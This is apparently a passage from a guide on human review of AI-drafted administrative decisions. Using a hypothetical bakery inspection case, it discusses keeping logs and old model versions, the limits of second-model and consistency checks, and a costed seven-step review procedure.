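Logs are most valuable when one error may have affected many businesses. Once the authority knows that the prompt had no field for circumstances, it can use the logs to find every decision drafted with that prompt, rerun the files with a corrected prompt and look for facts that the first drafts left out. An official then needs to examine only the cases where a new fact appears, though the corrected prompt may also miss relevant facts.

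To rerun old cases faithfully, an authority needs the version of the system that handled them. The 2023 version of Canada's directive requires departments that use proprietary software to keep every released version of its components and to retain the right to test them in an audit or court case. Keeping old versions is harder when a language model runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier may withdraw it. The authority should address access to old versions in the contract, and save the inputs and drafts regardless.

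### When a second model checks the first

A second model can check every draft within seconds, but how much it adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the official. Suppose each misses 40 percent of the wrong drafts. If their misses are independent, 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, but if they miss the same drafts, 40 percent still do, even though the authority may feel safer.

A checker that receives only the bakery draft and the extracted fields will find that the room, temperature and limit are correct, but it will miss the defrosting, which is missing from its input. A model from another company would miss it for the same reason.

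Chaturvedi and colleagues describe two kinds of automatic check, both of which can miss errors. The first puts the same question to a model several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning sign, for example when ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. This cannot catch an error the model makes confidently every time, and an extraction prompt without a field for circumstances could leave out the defrosting on every run. The second check measures the share of a draft's claims that a reference text supports. If the text supports three claims out of four, the draft scores 0.75, and the authority might send anything below 0.85 to a reviewer. The bakery draft could score much higher because each of its claims is based on a genuine record.

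A second model is more useful when its material and task differ from the first model's. It could read the inspector's original notes and list everything in the bakery's favour before it sees the draft. An ordinary program that compares company numbers would check for a repeat offence more cheaply and reliably than either model.

### A review procedure for the bakery case

No single check reliably finds all three defects in the bakery draft, so the procedure below combines several. The times are invented but should be realistic for a short file.

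| Step | Minutes | Defect it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The inspector compares the extracted facts with her notes | 3 | Missing defrosting |
| 2. The head of department reads the notes and photographs, then writes down the main facts, the rule and a likely measure before opening the draft | 10 | Missing defrosting |
| 3. She opens the register entry and compares the company numbers | 2 | Doubled fine |
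| 4. She reads the clause on whom section 21 binds and writes one sentence on why it covers this business | 4 | Wrong section |
| 5. She compares the draft with her own note, and accepts or rejects each measure separately | 6 | Differences from her own assessment |
| 6. The authority sends the bakery a notice with the facts, the calculation and the inspector's notes, and she reads the reply | 12 | Missing defrosting, doubled fine |
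| 7. She records her reasons, saves all versions and signs | 3 | None, but a later auditor can trace errors |

The official has three chances to discover the defrosting and two to discover the doubled fine. Only step 4 is likely to reveal the mistake about section 21, so the official has to write a sentence there instead of just ticking a box.

Correcting the defects removes the order for an automatic temperature log, and any fine then starts from 1,500 euros. The head of department still has to decide whether the defrosting explains the reading. She could send the inspector back for a second measurement, issue a warning or impose a smaller fine.

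The seven steps take 40 minutes. If writing the decision without a tool takes 90 minutes, and the notice and reply take 12 minutes in either case, the tool still saves about an hour. Skipping steps 1 to 5 would save another 25 minutes. For 10,000 fines a year, those steps take about 4,170 hours. If they raise the share of errors caught from 20 to 80 percent, they prevent 240 of the 400 potential wrong decisions, which works out to about 17 hours for each one prevented. At 50 euros an hour, each costs roughly 870 euros to prevent. That is good value for a 3,000-euro fine, but not for a letter about a missing label.

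Minor measures can have a lighter review. For a warning that does not go on the register, the inspector could check the extracted facts and the cited rule in about five minutes and sign the letter herself. If the authority sends 5,000 such warnings a year, it could fully re-examine a random sample of 300 (6 percent) after they are signed. A warning that the authority can later use to double a fine is not minor and should go through the full procedure.

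A decision to close a business needs more than the standard review. The head of department should write her decision and main reasons before the tool drafts anything, and a second official should read the file without seeing her conclusion. That might add 20 minutes. If customers are in immediate danger, the inspector can close the premises at once, and the second official can review the closure the next morning.
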